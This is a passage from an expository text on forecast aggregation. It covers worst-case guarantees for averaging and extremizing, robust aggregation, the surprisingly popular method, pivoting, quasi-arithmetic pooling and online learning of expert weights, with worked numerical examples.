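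To turn this into a limit on every rule, Neyman and Roughgarden let the sales in each region be normally distributed with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. The forecasts are then k independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean is the prior. Statisticians proved in 1951 that no way of estimating such a mean has a worst-case expected squared error below 1/k. The formula multiplies any error in the prior by k − 1, so the expected squared error in the total is at least (k − 1)²/k in the worst case. The variance of the total is k, so the best possible guarantee is

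1 − ((k − 1)/k)² = 2/k − 1/k²

The simple average achieves this for any mean, because it always moves 1/k of the way from the prior to the truth. In the five-region example, it moves 5 of the 25 units and its ratio is 0.36.

For two experts this ceiling is 0.75, but a different example lowers it to 0.706, which matches the guarantee for averaging. Each expert reports either 1 or −1, and they disagree about a third of the time. When they disagree, the correct answer is 0.91 in one version and −0.91 in the other, and nothing in the forecasts shows which version applies. The best compromise is 0, the average of the two reports, so averaging is optimal for two experts who satisfy the condition.

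### Extremizing with the prior

An aggregator who knows the prior can extremize the average by a factor d:

X = prior + d × (average − prior)

Neyman and Roughgarden find the factor with the best guarantee they can prove with their method. It is 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three and 1.58 for seven, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the panel grows. In the growth example, the three models' average is 1.67 points below the 3% prior. Multiplying this difference by 1.42 gives a forecast of about 0.6%, instead of the plain average of 1.3%. The guaranteed ratio approaches (3√3/2)/k, about 2.598/k, which is higher than any rule can guarantee without the prior.

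The factor has to be a compromise. If the experts' signals are independent and the quantity is their sum, the best factor is k, as with the sales managers. If all the experts see the same signal, they all report the correct answer and the best factor is 1. A factor between these two falls short of the omniscient forecast in one case and overshoots it in the other:

| Signals | Approximation ratio with factor d |
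|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 − ((k − d)/k)² |
| Fully shared | 1 − (d − 1)² |

The smaller of these two ratios is largest when they are equal. Setting (k − d)/k = d − 1 gives d = 2k/(k + 1), and both ratios are then

1 − ((k − 1)/(k + 1))² = 4k/(k + 1)²

With seven experts, the factor is 1.75 and the limit is about 0.44. This argument covers only rules that use a fixed factor. A different rule could extremize only when the forecasts differ, since they are identical when the signals are shared.

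Neyman closed this loophole with an example that contains both kinds of evidence. Each expert sees one shared piece and one private piece, all k + 1 pieces are normally distributed with the same variance, and the quantity is their sum. This extends the earlier example of two economists to k experts. The best rule gives each expert's difference from the prior a weight of 2/(k + 1), which is equivalent to extremizing the average by 2k/(k + 1). The shared piece is then counted 2k/(k + 1) times and each private piece 2/(k + 1) times. Since the correct count is 1, the rule overcounts the shared piece and undercounts each private piece by the same amount, (k − 1)/(k + 1). The ratio is again 4k/(k + 1)². An aggregator who knows the information structure can do no better, because the forecasts don't reveal how much of each one comes from the shared piece.

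Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, confirm that this limit is exact for additive evidence. We can check that the factor 2k/(k + 1) achieves it. If t of the k experts see a piece of evidence, the rule counts that piece 2t/(k + 1) times. This is always between 2/(k + 1) and 2k/(k + 1), so it never misses 1 by more than (k − 1)/(k + 1). For the wider class of projective substitutes, there is still a gap between what extremizing guarantees and the best known limit:

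| Approximation ratio | 2 experts | 3 experts | 7 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert, guarantee | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Average, guarantee | 0.706 | 0.520 | 0.248 |
| Any rule without the prior, upper limit | 0.706 | 0.556 | 0.265 |
| Extremized average, guarantee | 0.760 | 0.596 | 0.314 |
| Any rule with the prior, upper limit | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.438 |

The first row assumes only weak substitutes, and the others assume projective substitutes. Without the prior, looking for a better rule than the average would gain little. With the prior and three or more experts, a better rule than the extremized average may exist. For two experts, the limit of 0.760 applies even to an aggregator who knows how often each pair of forecasts occurs.

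These guarantees also apply to probabilities under the Brier score, provided that any result above 100% is cut back to 100%. For example, if the prior is 50% and seven experts average 90%, a factor of 1.58 gives 113%. Cutting this back to 100% always brings it closer to the omniscient forecast, so the guarantee still holds. Under the logarithmic score, however, a forecast of 100% risks an infinite penalty. Neyman leaves open what an aggregator can guarantee under that score, and suggests studying logarithmic pools whose weights need not add up to 1.

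### Do more experts make things worse?

The values in every row of the table fall from left to right. As with worst-case regret, they can fall because the benchmark improves, not because the forecasts get worse. Suppose a company has seven regions, and the aggregator averages the forecasts of some or all of the seven managers. The table measures improvement over the prior in units of the variance of one region's sales.

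| Managers consulted | Improvement from averaging | Improvement from pooling their evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 1.86 | 7 | 0.27 |

The average improves with each added manager, even though its ratio falls. The upper limits in the earlier table also cannot show that extra experts do harm, because an aggregator can always pick two at random and ignore the rest.

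Extra experts can, however, harm an aggregator who always averages all of them. Suppose one manager knows the total and the other six know only the prior. The average of all seven forecasts moves only a seventh of the way from the prior to the truth, so its ratio is 0.27, whereas copying the informed manager would give a ratio of 1. The benchmark is the same with one manager as with seven, so the fall in the ratio here reflects a worse forecast. To judge whether a larger panel has helped or hurt, we need to know both the ratio and how the benchmark changed.

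### When only the correlation is unknown

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies decisions made by an aggregator that does not know how its sources are correlated. The aggregator knows the prior and the accuracy of each source, and it sees every signal. An adversary controls only the correlation between the sources.

In their example, a health agency must decide which patients should get a new Covid treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu. One study measured how common coughs are with each disease, and another did the same for fever, but nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

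| Disease | Patients with a cough | Patients with a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | 90% | 50% |
| Flu | 50% | 90% |

Treating everyone with a cough gives an average payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5. A rule that uses both symptoms can do better or worse than the cough rule, depending on how the symptoms are correlated. For example, treating patients who have a cough or no fever gives 8.75 if the symptoms are independent within each disease, but 7.5 under the least favourable correlation.

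de Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than 8.5. With two possible states and two possible actions, relying on the best single source always gives the best guarantee. One correlation is enough to show this in the example. Suppose every patient has at least one of the two symptoms. Patients without a cough then all have a fever, and most of them have flu, so the agency should not treat them. Patients with a cough are worth treating whether or not they have a fever. Fever never changes the decision, so even an agency that knew this correlation would get only 8.5.

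For the general proof, we can describe any rule by its chance of treating a Covid patient and its chance of treating a flu patient. In the worst case, a rule that combines the sources can achieve only pairs of chances that the agency could also get by choosing at random between rules that use one source each. The expected payoff is linear in the two chances, so a random mixture of rules cannot have a higher expected payoff than the best rule in the mixture.

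The adversary in this model must choose one correlation for all patients before seeing any symptoms. In a related model from 2020, Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin limit how strong the correlation can be but let the adversary choose it after seeing the signals, so the worst correlation can differ from one patient to the next. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that their own approach suits a guideline for a whole population, while Levy and Razin's may suit a decision about one case.

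Itai Arieli and three colleagues showed in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (2025) that when many equally accurate advisers each recommend yes or no, following one chosen at random is optimal in the worst case, whether the goal is to maximize payoff or minimize regret. If each of 101 advisers is right 60% of the time and they all rely on the same evidence, no rule can be right more than 60% of the time. Following a random adviser achieves 60% however their evidence overlaps. A majority vote can be right just 21% of the time, which happens if all 101 advisers are right whenever the majority is right, but only 51 are wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

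This is consistent with the result that averaging beats a random expert. Averaging reduces squared error because it allows a compromise between forecasts, and a yes-or-no choice has no middle option. In the Covid example, a second source becomes useful again if there is a middle option. Suppose the agency can also choose an aggressive treatment, worth 50 to a patient with Covid and −50 to one with flu, which makes the original treatment a middle option. de Oliveira and colleagues split such a problem into steps and use the best source for each. Cough is the better guide to whether to treat at all, and fever to whether to choose the aggressive treatment over the original. Patients with a cough and no fever get the aggressive treatment, those with a fever and no cough get none, and the rest get the original. This guarantees a payoff of 12, compared with 10 from using either symptom alone.

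With two states and n possible actions, the aggregator never needs more than n − 1 sources. The robust rule can also follow any unanimous recommendation. Following one can be wrong when the aggregator knows that the signals are conditionally independent. In the earlier example with a prior of 90%, two forecasts of 70% combine to 38%.

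## Asking experts for more than one probability

When n experts share one piece of evidence and each also has one private piece, no rule that uses only their forecasts can have an approximation ratio above 4n/(n + 1)², which is about 4% for a hundred experts. Frongillo and colleagues show that the aggregator can remove this limit by asking one expert one more question.

Suppose three experts forecast a total made up of one piece they all know and three private pieces, each known to one expert. Measured from the prior, the shared piece adds 6 and the private pieces add 1, −3 and −2, so the true total is 2. The experts forecast 7, 3 and 4. The best rule that uses only the forecasts takes half their sum, which is 7. If the aggregator also asks the first expert what the second will forecast, she answers 6, because she knows the shared piece and his private piece is zero on average. Subtracting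 6 from each forecast gives the private pieces, and adding them to the shared piece gives the exact total, 6 + 1 − 3 − 2 = 2.

### Rewarding honest answers

An organizer can pay the second expert 1 − (r − Y)², where r is his report and Y is the outcome. His expected payment is highest if he reports what he expects. The organizer can pay the first expert by the same formula, with the second expert's report in place of the outcome. Since she expects him to be honest, she also does best by being honest. Frongillo and colleagues allow any set of questions that an organizer can link in this way, provided that every chain of payments ends at the outcome. Honesty is then the only equilibrium. Circular payments would fail because two experts paid only for predicting each other could both earn the maximum by always answering zero.

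Such questions have three costs:

- *Query complexity* is the number of questions.
- *Order complexity* is the depth of reasoning. A forecast of the outcome has order 1, a prediction of that forecast has order 2, and a prediction of that prediction has order 3.
- *Agent complexity* is the largest number of experts whose beliefs matter for a single answer.

The order of a prediction can be much lower or higher than the number of experts involved. Predicting the sum of everyone else's forecasts is only order 2, even though it involves the whole panel, and two experts can predict each other's predictions to any order.

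### What the extra questions achieve

Frongillo and colleagues prove their results for additive evidence. In this setting, asking each of n experts one question is enough for zero error, so the method needs no more answers than collecting ordinary forecasts. The first expert forecasts the outcome. The second predicts the outcome minus the first expert's answer, the third predicts the outcome minus the first two answers, and so on. The experts have to predict the earlier answers because they do not hear them.

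The pieces that the first two experts share cancel out, so the second expert's answer contains only the pieces that the first does not see. Each piece therefore counts once, in the answer of the first expert in the order who sees it. In the example, the answers are 7, −3 and −2, which add up to 2. The method also works when the aggregator does not know the prior. The five sales managers in the earlier example would answer 510, 0, −5, 5 and 15, which add up to the true total of 525.

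An aggregator who can ask only d questions can put one to each of d randomly chosen experts. The answers then cover every piece of evidence that at least one of these experts sees. In the worst case, all the evidence is private and the approximation ratio is d/n. No other set of d questions has a better guarantee. With a panel of a hundred, four such questions guarantee a ratio of 4%, slightly more than the 3.9% that the best rule can guarantee with all hundred ordinary forecasts.

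Frongillo and colleagues also consider an aggregator who can ask any number of questions but must keep both the depth and the number of experts involved in each to at most d. When one expert predicts another's forecast, the answer is the sum of the pieces that both see. With three experts, the aggregator can collect one such prediction for each pair and calculate

6/7 × (sum of the forecasts) − 4/7 × (sum of the pair predictions)

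A piece that one expert sees counts 6/7 times. A piece that two see counts 12/7 − 4/7 = 8/7 times, and one that all three see counts 18/7 − 12/7 = 6/7 times. Each count is within 1/7 of 1, so the error is at most 1/49, or about 2%, compared with 25% for forecasts alone.

In general, the number of times a piece counts is a polynomial of degree d in the number of experts who see it. The polynomial must be zero at zero, and the aggregator wants it to stay close to 1 from there up to n. Polynomials of higher degree can do this better. These are the guarantees that the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues give for 101 experts:

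| Largest depth and number of experts per question | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary forecasts) | 3.9% |
| 2 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 28.8% |
| 10 | at least 92.9% |
| 20 | at least 99.8% |

The change happens when d is near √n, which is about 10 here. When d is much smaller than √n, the ratio grows in proportion to d²/n and is close to zero for a large panel. When d is much larger, the error shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−4d/√n). The proof covers only *linear* rules, in which each question asks for a weighted sum of the outcome and other answers, and the aggregator combines the answers with fixed weights. The rule in the proof also uses an impractical number of questions, because it includes one about every group of up to d experts, and a panel of 101 contains about 19 trillion groups of ten.

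The aggregator doesn't need to know the information structure, but the experts must know it completely, including who sees which kind of evidence. The pieces of evidence must also be independent and add up to the quantity being forecast. A yes-or-no event cannot be a sum of this kind, because adding two independent uncertain numbers gives at least three possible totals. The theorems therefore apply to quantities such as sales, but not directly to the probability of a hurricane. Asking experts about each other's beliefs also doesn't help when the event depends on whether two coins differ and each expert sees one coin, because each expects the other to say 50% whichever side her own coin shows. Frongillo and colleagues leave correlated evidence to later work.

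### The surprisingly popular answer

An earlier method does apply to yes-or-no questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to agree. The method chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predict. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method chooses it.

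Prelec and colleagues compare a model of this question with a model of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The respondents in both models know the prior and how people would vote if each answer were correct, and they reason by Bayes' rule.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
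| Yes votes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

A yes voter on Philadelphia predicts that 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86% of voters will vote yes. A no voter predicts 71%, and the average prediction over all voters is 81%. The votes and confidences are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only these can answer both correctly, but the predictions differ. They would also differ between the two priors in the earlier example behind the many-expert theorem. When three-quarters of that panel report 75%, the experts expect this share to be 56% under one prior and 88% under the other.

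An answer gets a larger share of the votes when it is true than when it is false. Each respondent predicts a weighted average of those two shares, so nobody predicts more votes for the correct answer than it gets, and anyone who is unsure predicts fewer. This proof requires a very large crowd, two possible answers, and signals that are independent once the answer is fixed. With more answers, several can be surprisingly popular at once, and Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated formula. Rankings are harder still, since five candidates have 120 possible orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks people to predict only a top choice or a single ranking.

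A drawback of the rule for forecasting is that it returns an answer rather than a probability. It finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, but that answer may still be wrong about the future.

### Tests on facts and future events

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of 32 to 51 people judged whether the largest city in each American state was its capital, and 39 online workers answered 80 trivia questions. In addition, 25 dermatologists classified 80 images of skin lesions, and 20 art professionals and 20 students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for trivia. Majorities were unusually likely to be wrong in some of these tests. People often mistake a state's largest city for its capital, as they do with Philadelphia, and the researchers had chosen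 trivia questions about half of which the majority in a pilot study got wrong.

The results for future events are much weaker. Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested the rule on a season of American football. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrects a coding error in their study. Using the answers of online workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule picked the winner in 170 of 256 games, not 174 as first reported. This was better than 69 of 94 media experts but slightly worse than a majority vote of the same workers. In one game, 22% of the workers picked the Cleveland Browns, and on average they predicted that 20% would. The rule therefore chose the Browns, who lost.

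Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three preregistered studies for *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 American elections, and a group of mostly basketball enthusiasts predicted 465 games. They also looked separately at people who scored well on a knowledge test, and compared every method with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

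| Correct predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, high scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Elections, high scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, all participants | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

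The gains among high scorers amount to 2.5 football games and 3.5 elections, which could easily be chance. The rule suits questions about state capitals because some people know the answer and also know that others don't. Nobody knows the answer before a football game, so when an outcome gets slightly more votes than people predicted, that may only reflect poor guesses about how others would vote.

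### Correcting an average for shared evidence

Other methods improve a numerical forecast by using people's predictions of each other's estimates. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates. Their method, *pivoting*, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction.

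Suppose the shared evidence suggests 40, but the truth is 60. Half of a large crowd also have private evidence and give it half the weight in their estimates. Their estimates average 50, while everyone else says 40, so the crowd's average estimate is 45. People without private evidence expect others to say 40, and those with it expect others to average 42.5, so the average guess about others is 41.25. The crowd's average estimate is 3.75 higher than that guess, which shows that the private evidence points upward. Palley and Soll's *minimal pivot* adds this gap to the average estimate once, which gives 48.75.

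The ideal correction is the gap divided by pw, where p is the share of people with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Here that is 3.75/0.25 = 15, which brings the estimate to 60. But the aggregator doesn't know p or w, so *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes adding the gap twice, which gives 52.5. In this model, adding the gap m times multiplies the average's error by 1 − m × pw. Because pw lies between 0 and 1, two is the largest multiple that can never make the error bigger.

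Rilling compared the methods on twelve existing datasets. The table shows the root-mean-square errors for five of them.

| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| A biased coin's chance of heads, in points | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Hardest science statements, true or false | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
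| Basketball tournament, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot beat the average on all twelve datasets, but the gain was tiny for the 96 basketball games in the last row. As with the surprisingly popular rule, the method helped more with facts than with future events.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses the same two answers to weight people individually. Each person's weight is proportional to the distance between her own forecast and the average she expects from others. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 65% and 70%, and expect averages of 60%, 62% and 65%. The weights are in the ratio 40 : 3 : 5, and the combined forecast is 28%, compared with a simple average of 52%. The idea is that someone whose forecast differs from what she expects of others probably has private evidence. But someone who knows her views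 are unusual also gets a large weight, even if she has no such evidence.

Martinie and colleagues tested this on 500 true-or-false science statements, with 459 online participants each judging 100. When its forecasts were extremized by an amount chosen in advance, their method had a Brier score 0.062 lower than an average extremized in the same way, and 0.034 lower than the extremized minimal pivot. They expected little gain on the easiest statements, where most people are experts, and the method did not score better there. In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) developed a version of the surprisingly popular rule that also uses confidence. It beat the original rule on a set of 500 problems and gave more influence to people who were often right on similar problems.

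### How well people can predict one another

These experiments asked people only to predict others' answers, which is order 2 in the terms of Frongillo and colleagues. Even this can be difficult. Prelec and colleagues found that the average predicted vote was between 40% and 60% for 81% of their trivia questions, compared with 22% of the items in their other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's. In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that people's forecasts and guesses about others departed from the ideal ones, and that minimal pivoting helped less when the coin nearly always landed on the same side.

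Errors can matter far more in the schemes with perfect guarantees. In the example with one shared piece of evidence, the combined forecast is the sum of the forecasts minus n − 1 times the first expert's prediction. With 101 experts, an error of 1 in that prediction shifts the result by 100. The scheme with n questions counts each answer only once, but the last expert on a panel of 101 must predict the answers of a hundred others, who are also reasoning about the experts before them.

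People may also answer strategically. Someone who wants an answer to win under the surprisingly popular rule can predict very few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring method that rewards accurate predictions of the votes and gives higher scores for answers that are more popular than predicted. It does not require knowing the true answer, so an organizer can use it for questions that no later event will settle.

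## Choosing the rule by the score and learning weights from past forecasts

An aggregator who cannot ask the experts extra questions may still know how the combined forecast will be scored and how the experts' earlier forecasts turned out. The score alone is enough to choose a combination rule. Neyman and Roughgarden match each proper scoring rule with its own way of averaging forecasts, which they call *quasi-arithmetic pooling*. Under this match, the two most common scores correspond to the two most common pools.

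### A pool for each score

It helps here to treat a score as a reward, so that higher is better. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. For a yes-or-no event, the slope of this function, g(p), equals her score if the event happens minus her score if it does not. It therefore measures how much she has at stake in the outcome. The aggregator averages the experts' slopes and finds the probability that has the average slope:

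g(p*) = w₁g(p₁) + … + wₘg(pₘ)

G is convex for every proper score, so its slope keeps rising and only one probability can match. With more than two outcomes, g is the gradient of G, and the equation is the same.

The quadratic score that Neyman and Roughgarden use is 1 minus twice the Brier score. Its expected value is G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which has the slope 4p − 2. Because this slope is linear in p, averaging the slopes is equivalent to averaging the probabilities, which is the linear pool. The three hurricane forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70% have slopes of −1.6, −1 and 0.8. These average to −0.6, which is the slope at 35%, the average of the three forecasts.

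For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its slope is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Averaging the slopes therefore gives the logarithmic pool and a forecast of 31%. Other scores lead to different pools. For example, the less common spherical score, where G(p) is the square root of p² + (1 − p)², combines the same three forecasts into about 38%.

### The same gain whatever happens

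Neyman and Roughgarden's main argument for this choice is a max-min theorem. A combined forecast's gain is its score minus the weighted average of the experts' scores. The quasi-arithmetic pool has the same gain whichever outcome occurs, and every other forecast has a smaller gain in at least one outcome. The pool's gain is positive unless all the experts with positive weight agree.

In the hurricane example, a report of 35% beats the three models' average quadratic score by 0.13 whether the storm hits Miami or misses. This is twice the constant gain of 0.065 found earlier for the Brier score, because the scale is different. The table gives the gains for the three simple rules under both scores.

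| Report | Quadratic, hit | Quadratic, miss | Logarithmic, hit | Logarithmic, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (linear pool) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 31% (logarithmic pool) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25% (median) | −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

The gain is constant because the pool's score changes from one outcome to the other by exactly as much as the experts' average score does. No other forecast guarantees a larger gain. If some other forecast q scored at least as well as the pool p* in both outcomes, a forecaster who believed p* could report q without lowering their expected score, and a proper scoring rule doesn't allow that.

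The pool is also a compromise between the experts. If a given probability were correct, each expert would have an expected loss from reporting a different one, and the pool is the probability that makes the average of these losses as small as possible. The linear pool instead gives, whatever the score is, the probability of the event if one expert, chosen at random by weight, is right.

This optimality is measured only against a randomly chosen expert. When the experts agree, the pool repeats their forecast and gains nothing. Neyman and Roughgarden note that this may be undesirable if the experts have different evidence. The theorem is also about the worst outcome, not the expected score. If the true chance of a hit is 20%, a report of 25% has an expected quadratic gain of 0.17, which is more than the guaranteed 0.13.

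When an organizer pays several experts by the same score, the experts can raise their total score by coordinating their reports. If the owners of the three weather models agree beforehand to all report 35%, their total quadratic score rises by 0.39 whether or not the storm hits, and the organizer never sees their separate forecasts.

### Keeping up with the best expert

The max-min theorem takes the weights as given. An aggregator who forecasts repeatedly can learn them, and the oldest method is *exponential weights*, also known as Hedge. Let Lᵢ be expert i's total loss so far, where lower is better again. With K experts, the next weights are

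wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ) / (e^(−ηL₁) + … + e^(−ηL_K))

The constant η is the *learning rate*, which controls how much each result changes the weights. Suppose the three weather models start with equal weights, the loss is the Brier score and η is 2. The weight of the model that forecast 70% drops from a third to 17% if the storm misses and rises to 62% if the storm hits.

In the simplest version, the aggregator follows one expert at random, using the weights as probabilities. For losses between 0 and 1, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the expected hindsight regret against the best expert over T questions is at most

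(ln K)/η + ηT/2

The first term is the extra loss from not knowing at the start who is best, and the second is the extra loss from reacting to luck. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln K/T), where it equals √(2T ln K). For three experts and 1,000 questions this is about 47, or 0.047 per question. After 100,000 questions it is 0.0047 per question.

An aggregator who combines the forecasts can often do much better. Let W be the sum of the terms e^(−ηLᵢ), which starts at K. Suppose the aggregator can always find a forecast p such that, whatever the outcome,

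e^(−η × loss of p) ≥ weighted average of e^(−η × loss of pᵢ)

The right-hand side is the factor by which W shrinks on that question. If the aggregator's total loss is L, then W ends no higher than K × e^(−ηL). It also ends no lower than the best expert's own term. Putting these together and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ (best expert's loss) + (ln K)/η

The bound no longer includes the number of questions, so the total shortfall stays below the same constant however long the record grows. A loss is called *mixable* if such a forecast always exists. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) recounts Vladimir Vovk's proof that a constant bound is possible for these losses and no others.

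The logarithmic penalty is mixable with η = 1, and the linear pool is the forecast that meets the mixability condition. After each outcome, exponential weighting multiplies each expert's weight by the probability she gave to that outcome. Raiffa used the same adjustment to make a linear pool update correctly on new evidence, so with this penalty exponential weighting is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which expert is right.

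The Brier score requires a slightly different forecast. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) derives the formula for any number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event and the ordinary Brier score, η can be 2, so the aggregator's total score over the whole record is at most (ln K)/2 worse than the best expert's, or 0.55 for three experts. No method can guarantee a smaller gap. With equal weights, the formula combines the hurricane forecasts into 37.5%. Their plain average, 35%, would violate the inequality if the storm hit.

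A plain weighted average still has a constant bound if η is smaller. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) starts from this version, which also allows unequal initial weights. Under the Brier score, η must fall to 1/2, which makes the bound four times as large.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested their method on betting odds, which they converted to probabilities by taking the inverse of each price and rescaling to remove the bookmaker's margin. They used eight bookmakers' odds for 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers' odds for 10,087 tennis matches. The method's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker, although some bookmakers did badly and the leader kept changing. For football, the method's total loss was guaranteed to exceed the best bookmaker's by at most ln 8, or about 2.1, which is 0.0003 per match.

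### Keeping up with the best weights

Matching the best expert can be a poor goal, as in the earlier example of a hundred experts with independent clues. It is somewhat harder to match the best fixed weights, but quasi-arithmetic pooling makes those weights easier to learn.

Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the pool's score is a *concave* function of the weights, which means that the average of two sets of weights always scores at least as well as the two sets do on average. This is because averaging the weights also averages the slopes of the two pools they produce, so the new forecast is the quasi-arithmetic pool of those two forecasts. By the max-min theorem, it scores at least as well as they do on average.

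Concavity can fail if the pool and the score do not match. Suppose two experts report 10% and 50%, and the event happens. Their quadratic scores are −0.62 and 0.5, which average −0.06. The equally weighted logarithmic pool is 25% and scores −0.125, below that average. The linear pool is 30% and scores 0.02, above the average as the theorem requires.

When the score is concave, an aggregator can improve the weights step by step without getting stuck at a merely local optimum. *Gradient descent* does this after each outcome by moving every weight in the direction that would have improved the score. For a yes-or-no event, the push on expert i's weight is

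g(pᵢ) × (y − p*)

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the storm hits, y − p* is 0.65, and the pushes on the three models are −1.04, −0.65 and 0.52. The aggregator multiplies them by a step size and then shifts the weights so that they again add up to 1. With a step size of 0.1, equal weights become 27%, 31% and 42%.

For a bounded score, the hindsight regret over T questions against the best fixed weights is at most 3√m × M × √T, where m is the number of experts and M is the largest possible length of the gradient g. This holds even if an adversary picks every forecast and outcome. With three experts and the quadratic score, which runs from −1 to 1, the bound is about 7.3√T, or 0.23 per question after 1,000 questions and 0.007 after a million. The bound is therefore of little use for short records, though the method may do much better than it guarantees.

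Faster learning is possible for some scores. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, combined AI weather models whose relative accuracy varies with place and time. They used the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding up the squared errors for the event "below z degrees" over every threshold z. Their algorithm puts exponential weights on every possible mixture of the models, and not just on the models themselves. For N models and temperatures between a and b, its regret against the best fixed mixture is at most

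(b − a)(N − 1)/2 × ln T + constant

The logarithm arises because only mixtures very close to the best one are sure to do almost as well, and their share of all mixtures shrinks like 1/T^(N−1). The bound on the extra loss from exponential weights grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that share, just as it grows with ln K when the aim is to match the best of K experts.

Dhanuka and colleagues also trained a neural network on forecasts for India from 2019 to 2022 and added it to the pool as another expert. The network can learn patterns in the models' past errors, while the online weights protect against changes in those patterns. In tests on temperatures from 2024 and 2025, the combination improved on existing methods. The guarantee is loose at this scale, since with five models and a 50-degree range, its main term allows an average shortfall of 0.9 degrees over two years of daily forecasts.

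### The danger of a single confident mistake

The gradient-descent theorem does not cover the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. Neyman and Roughgarden's later work on this case gives a simple example in which the logarithmic pool fails completely. Suppose there are 100 questions and two experts, and the aggregator gives the first expert at least half the weight. On the first question, the first expert gives the event a probability of e^(−100), the second expert gives it 50%, and the event happens. The pool gives the event a probability of at most about e^(−50), so the aggregator's penalty is at least about 50. The second expert's penalty is only 0.7, and his forecasts are perfect from then on, so the aggregator can never catch up. The same construction works for any number of questions.

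A linear pool with equal weights would have given the event a probability of 25% and received a penalty of only 1.4. This is why the linear pool has good guarantees under the logarithmic score without further assumptions. The logarithmic pool needs protection against experts who are extremely confident and wrong.

Neyman and Roughgarden get that protection by assuming calibration. When a calibrated expert gives an event a tiny probability x, the event happens only a fraction x of the time. The pool's loss when it does happen is proportional to ln(1/x), so the expected loss from such errors is proportional to x ln(1/x), which never exceeds 0.37. On each question, an adversary may still choose any joint distribution of the forecasts and the outcome that keeps every expert calibrated, but the forecasts and the outcome are then drawn at random from that distribution.

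The aggregator must also set the weights before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise she could choose weights that make one rule imitate another. Given forecasts of 90% and 50%, for example, a logarithmic pool with 39% of the weight on the first gives 70%, the same as a simple average.

Under these assumptions, a relative of gradient descent called *online mirror descent* has an expected regret of order √T × log T against the best fixed weights. It adjusts small weights more cautiously than large ones. The main difficulty in the proof is that the adversary can give excellent information to an expert whose weight is very small. But each time this happens, that expert's weight grows, which limits later attacks of the same kind. The result also holds when experts are imperfectly calibrated, as long as none understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. For example, an expert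 can say 1% for events that happen 3% of the time, but not 0%.

| Benchmark | Setting | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | Any loss between 0 and 1, following an expert at random | √(T ln K) |
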